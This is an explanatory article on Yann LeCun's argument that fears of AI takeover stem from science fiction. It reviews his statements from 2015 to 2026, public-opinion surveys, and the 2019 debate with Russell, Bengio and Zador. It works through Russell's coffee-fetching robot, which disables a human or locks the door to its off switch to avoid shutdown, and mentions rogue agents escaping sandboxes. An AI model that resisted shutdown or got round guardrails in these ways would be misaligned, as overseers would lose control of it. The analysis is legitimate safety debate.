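# Yann LeCun's claim that fears of AI catastrophe come from science fiction

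## What LeCun has claimed, from 2015 to 2026

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that current artificial intelligence (AI) is based on. He is probably the best-known expert to reject the idea that AI could destroy or overpower humanity. He argues that the fear of an AI takeover comes more from films such as *The Terminator*, and from a habit of attributing human drives to machines, than from how engineers build AI systems.

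LeCun rejects the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. He accepts that AI can do other kinds of harm. His argument depends on distinguishing objectives from built-in drives. An objective is the quantity that an AI system's builders design or train it to maximise or minimise, such as the number of games it wins. A built-in drive is a motive that evolution or a designer puts into an agent directly, such as hunger or a wish for status. LeCun thinks a machine can pursue an objective very capably without any of the drives that make people dangerous to each other.

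LeCun joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, New York University in 2003 and Facebook (now Meta) in 2013, according to 20VC's *Yann LeCun on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Dominate Humanity* (2023). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now warn that AI could cause human extinction. After years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman. He still teaches at New York University. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, co-wrote the best-known statement of the argument with him.

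### Early statements, 2015 to 2017

In September 2015 the BBC asked LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might threaten humanity. He replied that many of the people who said such things were not AI researchers. In the BBC's *Intelligent Machines*, he called takeovers in the style of *The Terminator* or *Ex Machina* entertaining topics but "not realistic at all". He said people believe in them because humans are the only intelligent beings we know well, so we struggle to imagine an intelligent being without human drives and failings. The drives he listed were self-preservation, the wish to reproduce, and a need for food, which he said leads to a need for power. He said our brains come with these drives, but he saw "absolutely no reason" to build robots that have them.

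The following year, LeCun wrote in a Facebook post that a "Terminator style" takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He jokingly labelled the post as not really serious, and ended it by proposing that if anyone did build a malevolent general intelligence, others could build a narrow AI whose only skill was destroying it. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), by Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, quotes the post.

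He seems to have meant that proposal more seriously than the label suggests, because he repeated it in a question-and-answer session on Quora later in 2016. He wrote that a specialised machine would beat a general one with the same computing power, just as a shark or a virus can kill a much cleverer human. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* quotes the main passages. LeCun did not rule out an AI catastrophe, but wrote that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He added that the will to dominate is a human trait that only some humans have, and that machines would be violent or jealous only if somebody explicitly made them so.

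In 2017 LeCun told The Verge that for years every article about AI had come with a picture of the Terminator ("It was always Terminator, 100 percent"), and that he was glad to see fewer of them. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* also quotes his view that AI was "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence. This is a claim about timing, which he made often in these years. Castellanos (2017) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that he thought human-level machines were still decades off.

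In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, an interview held backstage at a conference the same year, the interviewer described a hypothetical machine with no human failings. A hedge fund programs a bot to maximise returns, and the bot finds that the best way to do so is to buy up food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that laws and checks already restrain companies, which also maximise a single quantity, and that AI would get similar ones. He did not argue that the bot would lack a drive to do harm. He added that learning to build safe AI would take some time, as it had with aeroplanes.

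### "Don't Fear the Terminator", 2019

LeCun and Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network on 26 September 2019. It is the fullest written version of the argument, and most later discussion refers back to it.

LeCun and Zador begin with two films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew to save itself. In *The Terminator* a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. They write that science fiction like this has made it seem almost a natural law that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include ruling over humans. They ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answer that "it wouldn't."

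That answer rests on LeCun and Zador's definition of intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition intelligence is a means, and the goal must come from elsewhere. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured whatever helped them survive and reproduce and fixed those aims as instincts in the nervous systems of even very simple organisms. Intelligence was one more adaptation that served those aims, like claws or flight. LeCun and Zador write in Scientific American that it no more creates a drive to dominate "than horns do".

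Natural selection never acted on AI systems, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. LeCun and Zador credit the novelist Isaac Asimov with seeing this when he proposed his First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

LeCun and Zador here attribute the common expectation that a clever machine would want power to our ancestry rather than to films. Intelligence helped individuals among our often violent primate ancestors win status and mates, so we tend to conflate intelligence with dominance. They suggest we might see less of a link if we had descended from orangutans or elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate.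 Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, though rival males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that the wish to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and they add that the humans who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

The last part of the article discusses dangers that worry LeCun and Zador more than an accidental takeover. They think that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, perhaps creating new forms of warfare. They argue that even a third world war fought by superintelligent robots would be under human command, and that "we will have only ourselves to blame". They cite an estimate that AI may in the long run displace 47% of jobs in the United States, and they expect inequality of wealth and income to grow unless governments change taxes and spending. They also mention failures in systems on which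 lives depend, and risks that nobody has thought of yet. They say that talk of the Terminator distracts people from all these dangers.

The only safeguard LeCun and Zador mention is Asimov's law, and they do not discuss how fast AI might improve. On Facebook that year, LeCun responded to an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell by writing that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would leave "safeguard terms" out of a superintelligent machine's objective (quoted in the newsletter Parlons Futur).

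### Science fiction and sudden superintelligence, 2023

The debate drew a larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun publicly disagreed several times within a few weeks.

At a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June, LeCun said that a takeover by AI was "a projection of human nature on machines". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, also quotes him as saying that a future AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who found a design unsafe would simply not build it. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

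Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reported that LeCun gave another explanation for the fear at the same event. He said people see that nobody can fully control large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots, and imagine a superintelligence with the same faults. LeCun agreed that LLMs were unsafe but did not expect future AI to work that way. Unlike his explanation about films, this one starts from something true about real machines.

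On 22 June, LeCun took part in a Munk Debate, part of a public debate series in Toronto, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. In an interview recorded before the debate, LeCun described a story in which engineers turn on a machine and it immediately surpasses human intelligence. "That's science fiction," he said (The Hub, 2023). He was now applying the label to the speed of the change, rather than to the machine's wish to rule, as he had in 2015 and 2019. He said engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and gradually make them smarter. If safety proved impossible, they would stop, as an earlier generation had given up on nuclear-powered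 cars. On Twitter, he called such a sudden leap, known as a "hard takeoff", "utterly impossible", as quoted by a commenter under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a final swing of three points to LeCun and Mitchell, which works out at about 64% to 36%, although a figure of 61% to 39% also circulated. Under the rules the larger shift wins, so LeCun's side won even though most of the audience still disagreed with it. The result matters little, because the voting system failed at the end of the evening and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so the shift may reflect who replied.

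LeCun made the connection with fiction most directly in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He told the Financial Times that science fiction and the Terminator scenario had conditioned people to believe that machines would take control once they became smarter than humans. He had previously called the films unrealistic but had mostly traced the error to human psychology rather than to the films. He also gave a new example for his old point about intelligence and dominance: if the cleverest people wanted to rule, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful, which he was not. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* sums up his position as one in which humans stay the "apex species" even alongside superhuman AI.

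In the same interview he said that leading AI companies that asked for regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. He had made a milder version of this charge in Paris in June. Meta, his employer, was giving away its models while its rivals kept theirs closed, and Kahn thought it "probably no coincidence" that LeCun's views fitted that strategy.

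### From the Fridman podcast to Seoul, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun to explain what "AI doomers" believe and where they go wrong. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he named two false assumptions. The first is that superintelligence will arrive as a single event. He expected machines roughly as smart as a cat or a parrot to come first, and many groups to improve on them step by step. The second is that an intelligent system must want to take over. He said that AI systems will not be a species competing with ours, and that a designer would have to hardwire a desire to dominate. Evolution, he argued, hardwired that desire in social animals, including humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves, but not in orangutans, which are "as smart as we are, almost".

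He also said more than before about safeguards. He said an AI that optimises an objective can have guardrails, which are terms or rules that rule out harmful behaviour, such as "Obey humans" or a rule against obeying a person who wants to hurt others. LeCun admitted that designing them is "not a simple problem" and that some would fail in unexpected ways. He said engineers would then correct them, as they had spent decades correcting turbojets, and he called it ridiculous to think that one slight error would kill everyone. If some system did go rogue, he said, well-behaved AI systems could police it.

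When Fridman asked about the psychology of the doomers, LeCun described a general fear of new things and did not mention films. He said people had expected electricity to kill everyone and had blamed jazz and comic books for social problems. Later that year he told the Wall Street Journal, more bluntly, that worries about AI's threat to humanity were "complete BS". 80 Level quoted the phrase in its headline, *Chief Meta Researcher Describes Concerns Over AI as "Complete BS"*.

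LeCun still expects machines to become as capable as people. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. He says "we will still be their boss" and pictures them as a staff of research assistants, some better at science than the scientists who direct them.

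By 2026 he was also blaming the heads of AI companies for the fear. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), published in May, he said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. He advised ignoring chief executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". On 1 October Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported an interview in which he also blamed leaky sandboxes for recent incidents with rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Ten years earlier, on Quora, he had said he was not calling a catastrophe impossible.

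LeCun spoke at an event on industrial AI in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, describes his main subject, the "world models" that AMI Labs is developing to predict the physical consequences of actions. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had recently raised the possibility of losing control of AI and the case for slowing its development. LeCun opposed a slowdown. He said that AI taking over the world is only science fiction and that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity. Park (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports him saying that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. He argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule over people.

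### The argument in five premises

LeCun's statements over these eleven years fit together as five premises, though he has never set out the whole argument as a numbered list. He has also said often since 2015 that dangerous machines are a long way off, and since 2016 that good AI could defeat bad AI. Both claims would lower the risk if true, but the five premises do not depend on either.

1. The fear of an AI takeover comes from fiction and from projecting human nature onto machines. Projection is there from 2015 onwards. LeCun dismissed the film plots in 2015 and complained about the pictures in 2017, but he said outright that science fiction had conditioned people only in October 2023.
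2. An agent seeks to dominate others only if it has a built-in drive to do so, and intelligence does not supply one. He sketched this in 2015 and 2016, argued it at length with Zador in 2019, and repeated it in 2023 and 2024.
3. Machines will lack that drive unless somebody deliberately adds it. This has accompanied the second premise since 2015. The appeal to natural selection dates from 2019.
4. Designers will add guardrails. In 2016 this was little more than confidence that engineers would not be stupid. Laws and checks followed in 2017, safeguard terms in the objective in 2019, and specific examples of guardrails in 2024. In Seoul he spoke of safety standards.
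5. Progress will be gradual enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them. The comparison with aeroplanes in 2017 hints at this, and the 2019 article leaves it out. It became central in June 2023, and he relied on it again in 2024 and in October 2026.

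## Whether fear of AI comes from science fiction

LeCun's first premise is about what causes a belief, so it can be tested against surveys and the historical record. The public and the researchers who warn about AI may have got their fears from different sources, and the evidence on the two groups is quite different.

### The public

Films do supply many of people's images of AI. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, and when asked to imagine a very bad future, many thought first of *The Terminator*. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing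 AI narratives* thought that the dominant stories about AI owe more to science-fiction authors than to the technology.

People can imagine a future without expecting it, however, and Vicsek and Pinter asked students about the two separately. Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought that films exaggerate a real problem, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided. In the half of the interviews that took place in 2024 and 2025, students relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots. The sample is small and unrepresentative, so it is better evidence of how people use films than of how many people have been frightened by them.

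The best-known experiment on the question concerns autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published it in 2018 and summarised it for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons, and tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample got these questions before the ones about weapons, as a reminder of the films, and half got them afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Only the keenest science-fiction fans were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so after the reminder. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned fiction.

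In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether images of AI affect support for it. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or film villains (the Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* series), or with no picture. They combined these at random with a hopeful sentence about AI, an alarming one that mentioned "the end of humanity", both sentences or neither. The pictures had no significant effect on support for AI by themselves, but they mattered slightly in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among people who saw the alarming sentence with Skynet and Ultron.

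The same survey asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, under 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control, but people who followed technology news were more likely to do so. Six months later, the team interviewed 1,205 of the respondents again. Science-fiction viewing alone did not predict a change in their support for AI, but heavy viewing combined with frequent talk about technology was associated with a fall in support.

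This is weak evidence either way. All three surveys predate ChatGPT, and they measured support for AI or for a type of weapon, not fear of a takeover. Some other surveys find that people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of robots and AI, but viewers choose what they watch, so the films may not be the cause. The experiments tested one short reminder, while LeCun's claim is about decades of exposure. Testing that would require comparing people who grew up with these films and people who had never come across their ideas. The Budapest student who had not seen *The Terminator* suggests that the second group would be hard to find.

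Films don't explain sudden changes in fear of AI well. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose within months during 2025, when *The Terminator* was already over forty years old. News and direct experience of AI seem more likely causes. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' strongest concern about AI science was its potential for unintended consequences, which doesn't look much like a film plot. Whether media exposure causes such views remains an open question.

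### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In their 2019 article, LeCun and Zador also complained that talk of the Terminator distracts people from the real dangers of AI. Hoes and Gilardi (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025) tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes on measures that included how capable AI was of causing them and how much they would matter.

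The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with LeCun's view. But the difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

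So the distraction charge looks weak as a claim about public opinion. It might still hold for legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money and whom these experiments did not study. The experiments do show that news coverage can make people somewhat more worried about an AI catastrophe, but that is evidence about news rather than science fiction.

### The researchers

Researchers made the main arguments for worrying about a takeover long before *The Terminator* came out in 1984. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". Max Tegmark cited Turing when he told The Hub that the idea is old. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that if machines act too fast for people to interrupt them, we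 had better be sure that the purpose we put into them is the one we really want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, added a third idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called such a machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

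Fiction does appear in this history. Turing referred to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Wiener to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice. Good remarked that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". But all three gave reasons that a reader can check without having read the stories. Good also influenced science fiction by advising Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

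Later writers made the argument more precise. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing machine could resist attempts to switch it off, because it needs to be running to win games. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its makers told it to produce as many as possible. Like LeCun, Bostrom warned against projecting human motives onto machines.

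In the technical version of these scenarios, a machine competently pursues a badly specified goal. It need not become self-aware or hostile, as the machines do in *The Terminator*. In the Hub interview, Tegmark compared this to the way people have driven other species extinct as a by-product of cutting down rainforest to make money.

LeCun and Zador put the actions of HAL, the computer in *2001*, down to self-preservation, but HAL is closer to the technical version than they suggest. In the film, HAL refuses to let the astronauts disconnect it, and the reason it gives is that the mission is too important to let them jeopardise it.

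Hinton and Bengio did not cite films when they changed their minds in 2023. Hinton told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer believed it. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of the same model can share what each one learns. LeCun gave The Hub a similar account, saying Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" on realising that progress was faster than he had thought. LeCun objected to a step in Hinton's reasoning, the expectation that intelligent systems would dominate, and this objection did not concern science fiction.

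ChatGPT's abilities surprised Bengio. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and now thought it might be a few years or a couple of decades away. He wrote that year that a dangerous system could arise either because somebody wanted one or because its designers had specified its goals badly. By 2025 he was concerned about machines with "preservation goals" of their own, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

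Hinton and Bengio may not be typical of their field. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and existential risk was not the main answer. But Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave outcomes such as human extinction a 5% chance. The two results are compatible, since someone can take a 5% chance seriously and still worry more about disinformation.

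### Culture inside the AI companies

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, made a charge similar to LeCun's in an October 2026 interview with the newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that many young employees of AI companies have no real engineering experience and meet to discuss "grand science-fiction ideas", as people once did in Parisian cafés.

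According to Jordan, Hinton thinks that we have worked out how the brain works, that we can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that pooling what the copies learn would produce exponential growth. Jordan said that none of these steps is credible. He seems to use "science fiction" here more to mean far-fetched than to say that Hinton got the idea from a story. This objection is more serious than the one about films, because it would count against the argument wherever Hinton had found it.

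LeCun gave Fortune another explanation the same week. Constantin quotes him as saying that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into reducing AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and said its followers inside the AI companies suffer from a "paranoia" that leads to poor decisions. He also pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has denied being an effective altruist.

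The influence of effective altruism is a more plausible explanation of opinion inside the companies than *The Terminator* is. People pick up worries from their colleagues, and a movement that pays for research on a danger will attract people who already believe in that danger. But effective altruism is only about fifteen years old, so it cannot explain the fears of Turing, Wiener or Good, and Hinton and Bengio had other reasons for theirs. It also competes with LeCun's older explanation, because the more these employees learned their fears from each other, the less films are needed to explain them.

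### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if films had caused every fear of AI, the fears could still be correct. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, LeCun recalls seeing *2001* at the age of nine and becoming "fascinated by the very idea of AI". It would be the same mistake to dismiss his research because a film got him interested in AI.

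Like LeCun, critics of AI risk often argue against it by pointing to where the idea came from. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that described the risk as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". That history may be accurate, but a thought experiment can be sound even if it comes from the fringes.

The origin of a belief matters when the believer has no other reason to hold it. Suppose someone expects an AI takeover only because of films. Screenwriters choose murderous machines because they make a good story, and would do so whether or not real machines were dangerous. The films are therefore no evidence about real machines. The belief might still be true, but this person should be only as worried as other evidence warrants. If the person also has an argument, or relies on an expert who has one, whether the belief is justified depends on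 how good that argument is.

Fiction could bias researchers too, especially when they put a number on the risk. No argument from Turing to Bostrom yields a figure such as 5%, so people who give one are relying partly on an overall impression, which vivid stories can affect. Fiction could also make people less worried. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble science-fiction plots.

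LeCun's first premise can therefore show, at most, that widespread public fear is weak evidence of danger. The researchers' case does not rest on public fear, so to answer it he needs his second premise, that a machine without a built-in drive to dominate has no reason to seek control.

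## Whether a machine needs a drive to dominate to be dangerous

LeCun's strongest argument is that intelligence does not by itself make anyone want to rule. In a 2023 social media post, which The Decoder covered in *'Apex species'*, he predicted that AI will surpass people in every domain but that humans will still be the "apex species". By this he meant the species that sets the agenda, which need not be the most intelligent one.

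As evidence, LeCun has often contrasted animals that live in hierarchies, such as wolves, with clever but largely solitary ones, such as orangutans. He also says that the cleverest people, Einstein among them, seldom seek power. So the wish to dominate seems to depend on whether a species lives in hierarchies, and on individual temperament. LeCun added that politicians and executives often have advisers more intelligent than they are, and that most of those advisers don't want the top job. He wrote that we will design AI to resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In another post, which Futurism quoted, he asked why people should feel threatened by leading machines smarter than themselves when leaders already lead staff who are smarter than they are.

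The comparison between species is good evidence that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. The staff member is a weaker example, because LeCun assumes the machine will be as loyal as an adviser, which is the point in dispute. Some advisers take over, and *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun's post on the forum LessWrong, points out that dictators often start out in such positions.

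People who fear an AI takeover mostly agree with LeCun that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. Bostrom calls this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that training a machine to be very good at reasoning about means and ends does not guarantee that it will value human welfare or have any aversion to power. LeCun and Zador had made the same distinction between means and goals in Scientific American. Both their conclusion that a clever machine need not want power and Bostrom's conclusion that it need not care about us follow from this distinction.

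### Power as a means to something else

In his second premise, LeCun goes further than the orthogonality thesis by also claiming that an agent seeks to dominate others *only* if it has a built-in drive to do so. His critics reply that an agent can seek power as an instrumental goal, one it pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, published in 2012, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The usual examples are survival, acquiring resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

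A commenter on the LessWrong reply gave the example of people who poison ants very effectively because the ants are in the kitchen, though people have no instinct to do so and most get no pleasure from it.

Axios raised a version of this argument with LeCun in 2017, when it asked him about the hedge-fund bot that destroys food supplies. He had said in a talk that fears of a takeover assume machines with human failings such as greed, but this bot needed none, and its programmer might never have anticipated the plan. LeCun answered that society's "checks and balances" would restrain AI as they restrain companies. That is sensible for a bot with the resources of an ordinary hedge fund, but it leaves open the possibility that the bot might try. It also relies on institutions being stronger than the bot, rather than on the bot having no drive to dominate.

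### The Facebook debate of 2019

LeCun and his critics argued this point most directly on Facebook in the autumn of 2019, in the comments under LeCun's link to "Don't Fear the Terminator". The debate began when a commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that he had never addressed the argument from instrumental goals. Ben Pace copied the thread to a public forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

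Stuart Russell then described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best plan for fetching the coffee must include pressing the button. The robot needs no hatred, emotions or survival instinct to reach this plan. He had earlier told Vanity Fair that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead" and that LeCun's view of self-preservation was mathematically false.

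When Bengio asked LeCun to respond, he gave five replies:

1. The robot's interest in preserving itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms when they discover bad behaviour. Education and laws do this for humans.
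4. Even a superintelligent machine has a body and physical needs, so people could attack it.
5. A second machine built solely to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing resources.

LeCun does not use any of his five replies to defend the premise that a machine needs a built-in drive to be dangerous. In the first, he accepts that the robot has a reason to preserve itself until it has finished its task. That limit is reassuring for a robot fetching coffee, but less so for a machine whose objective never ends, such as making as much money as possible. The second and third replies are about safeguards, and the last two are about defeating the machine after those safeguards have failed.

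Zador disputed the robot's plan instead, questioning whether switching off the human is the best solution. He argued that killing people is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct answer that hardly anyone would pick. He suggested that humans think of killing first because it is one of their default solutions.

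Russell answered that the plan is optimal in the problem as he had specified it. He added that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador had offered the force field as a harmless alternative, but it would leave people with no control over the machine.

LeCun then did address the second premise. He wrote that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would dominate each other too. But orangutans live and feed mostly alone and have little to gain from ruling each other, so Bostrom's thesis would not lead us to expect much domination among them either.

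The participants also argued about whether anyone would build such a machine. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, asked why we would make machines that do not share our values. Russell replied that we do it all the time, because engineers normally build systems to optimise one fixed objective, such as the number of clicks on social media posts. LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook's platform was not very intelligent but reached billions of people for hours a day, and its designers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun said it was unremarkable that the company had corrected side effects after they appeared.

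Competent people at Facebook built a powerful ranking system with a bad objective, so Russell was right that nobody needs to be unbelievably stupid to make this mistake. They then changed the objective, so LeCun was right that mistakes can be corrected. But unlike Facebook's system, Russell's robot can work out that its engineers are about to change it.

Partway through the dispute, Bengio suggested that it came down to whether people can handle "value misalignment", the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. He also worried that even if safe designs exist, somebody foolish or greedy might release an unsafe one, a possibility the others had barely discussed.

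### Working through the coffee example

Russell set his example in a Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard mathematical model of making decisions over time. An MDP has states the world can be in and actions the agent can take. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward on average.

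Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else has any value. If the robot leaves the human alone, there is a 2% chance that the human switches it off before it delivers the coffee. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.98 on average, and disabling the human is worth 1, so the robot disables the human. It would do the same if the chance were smaller, as long as it was above zero.

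Suppose the designers add a guardrail, a penalty of 0.5 for disabling a human. Disabling the human is now worth only 0.5, so the robot does best to leave the human alone. This is LeCun's point about safeguard terms, and in this case he is correct. But the robot may have an action the designers did not list, such as locking the door between the human and the switch. Locking the door protects the coffee just as well and carries no penalty, so it is worth 1.

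| What the robot does | Value with no guardrail | Value with a penalty of 0.5 for disabling a human |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Disables the human | 1 | 0.5 |
| Locks the door to the switch | 1 | 1 |

Let *R* be the value of the task and *p* the chance that the human switches the robot off. Let *q* be the chance that interfering with the human makes the robot fail the task, and *c* the penalty for interfering. Interfering has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*R* − *c*, and leaving the human alone has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*R*. So in general, the robot does better by interfering whenever *c* is less than (*p* − *q*)*R*.

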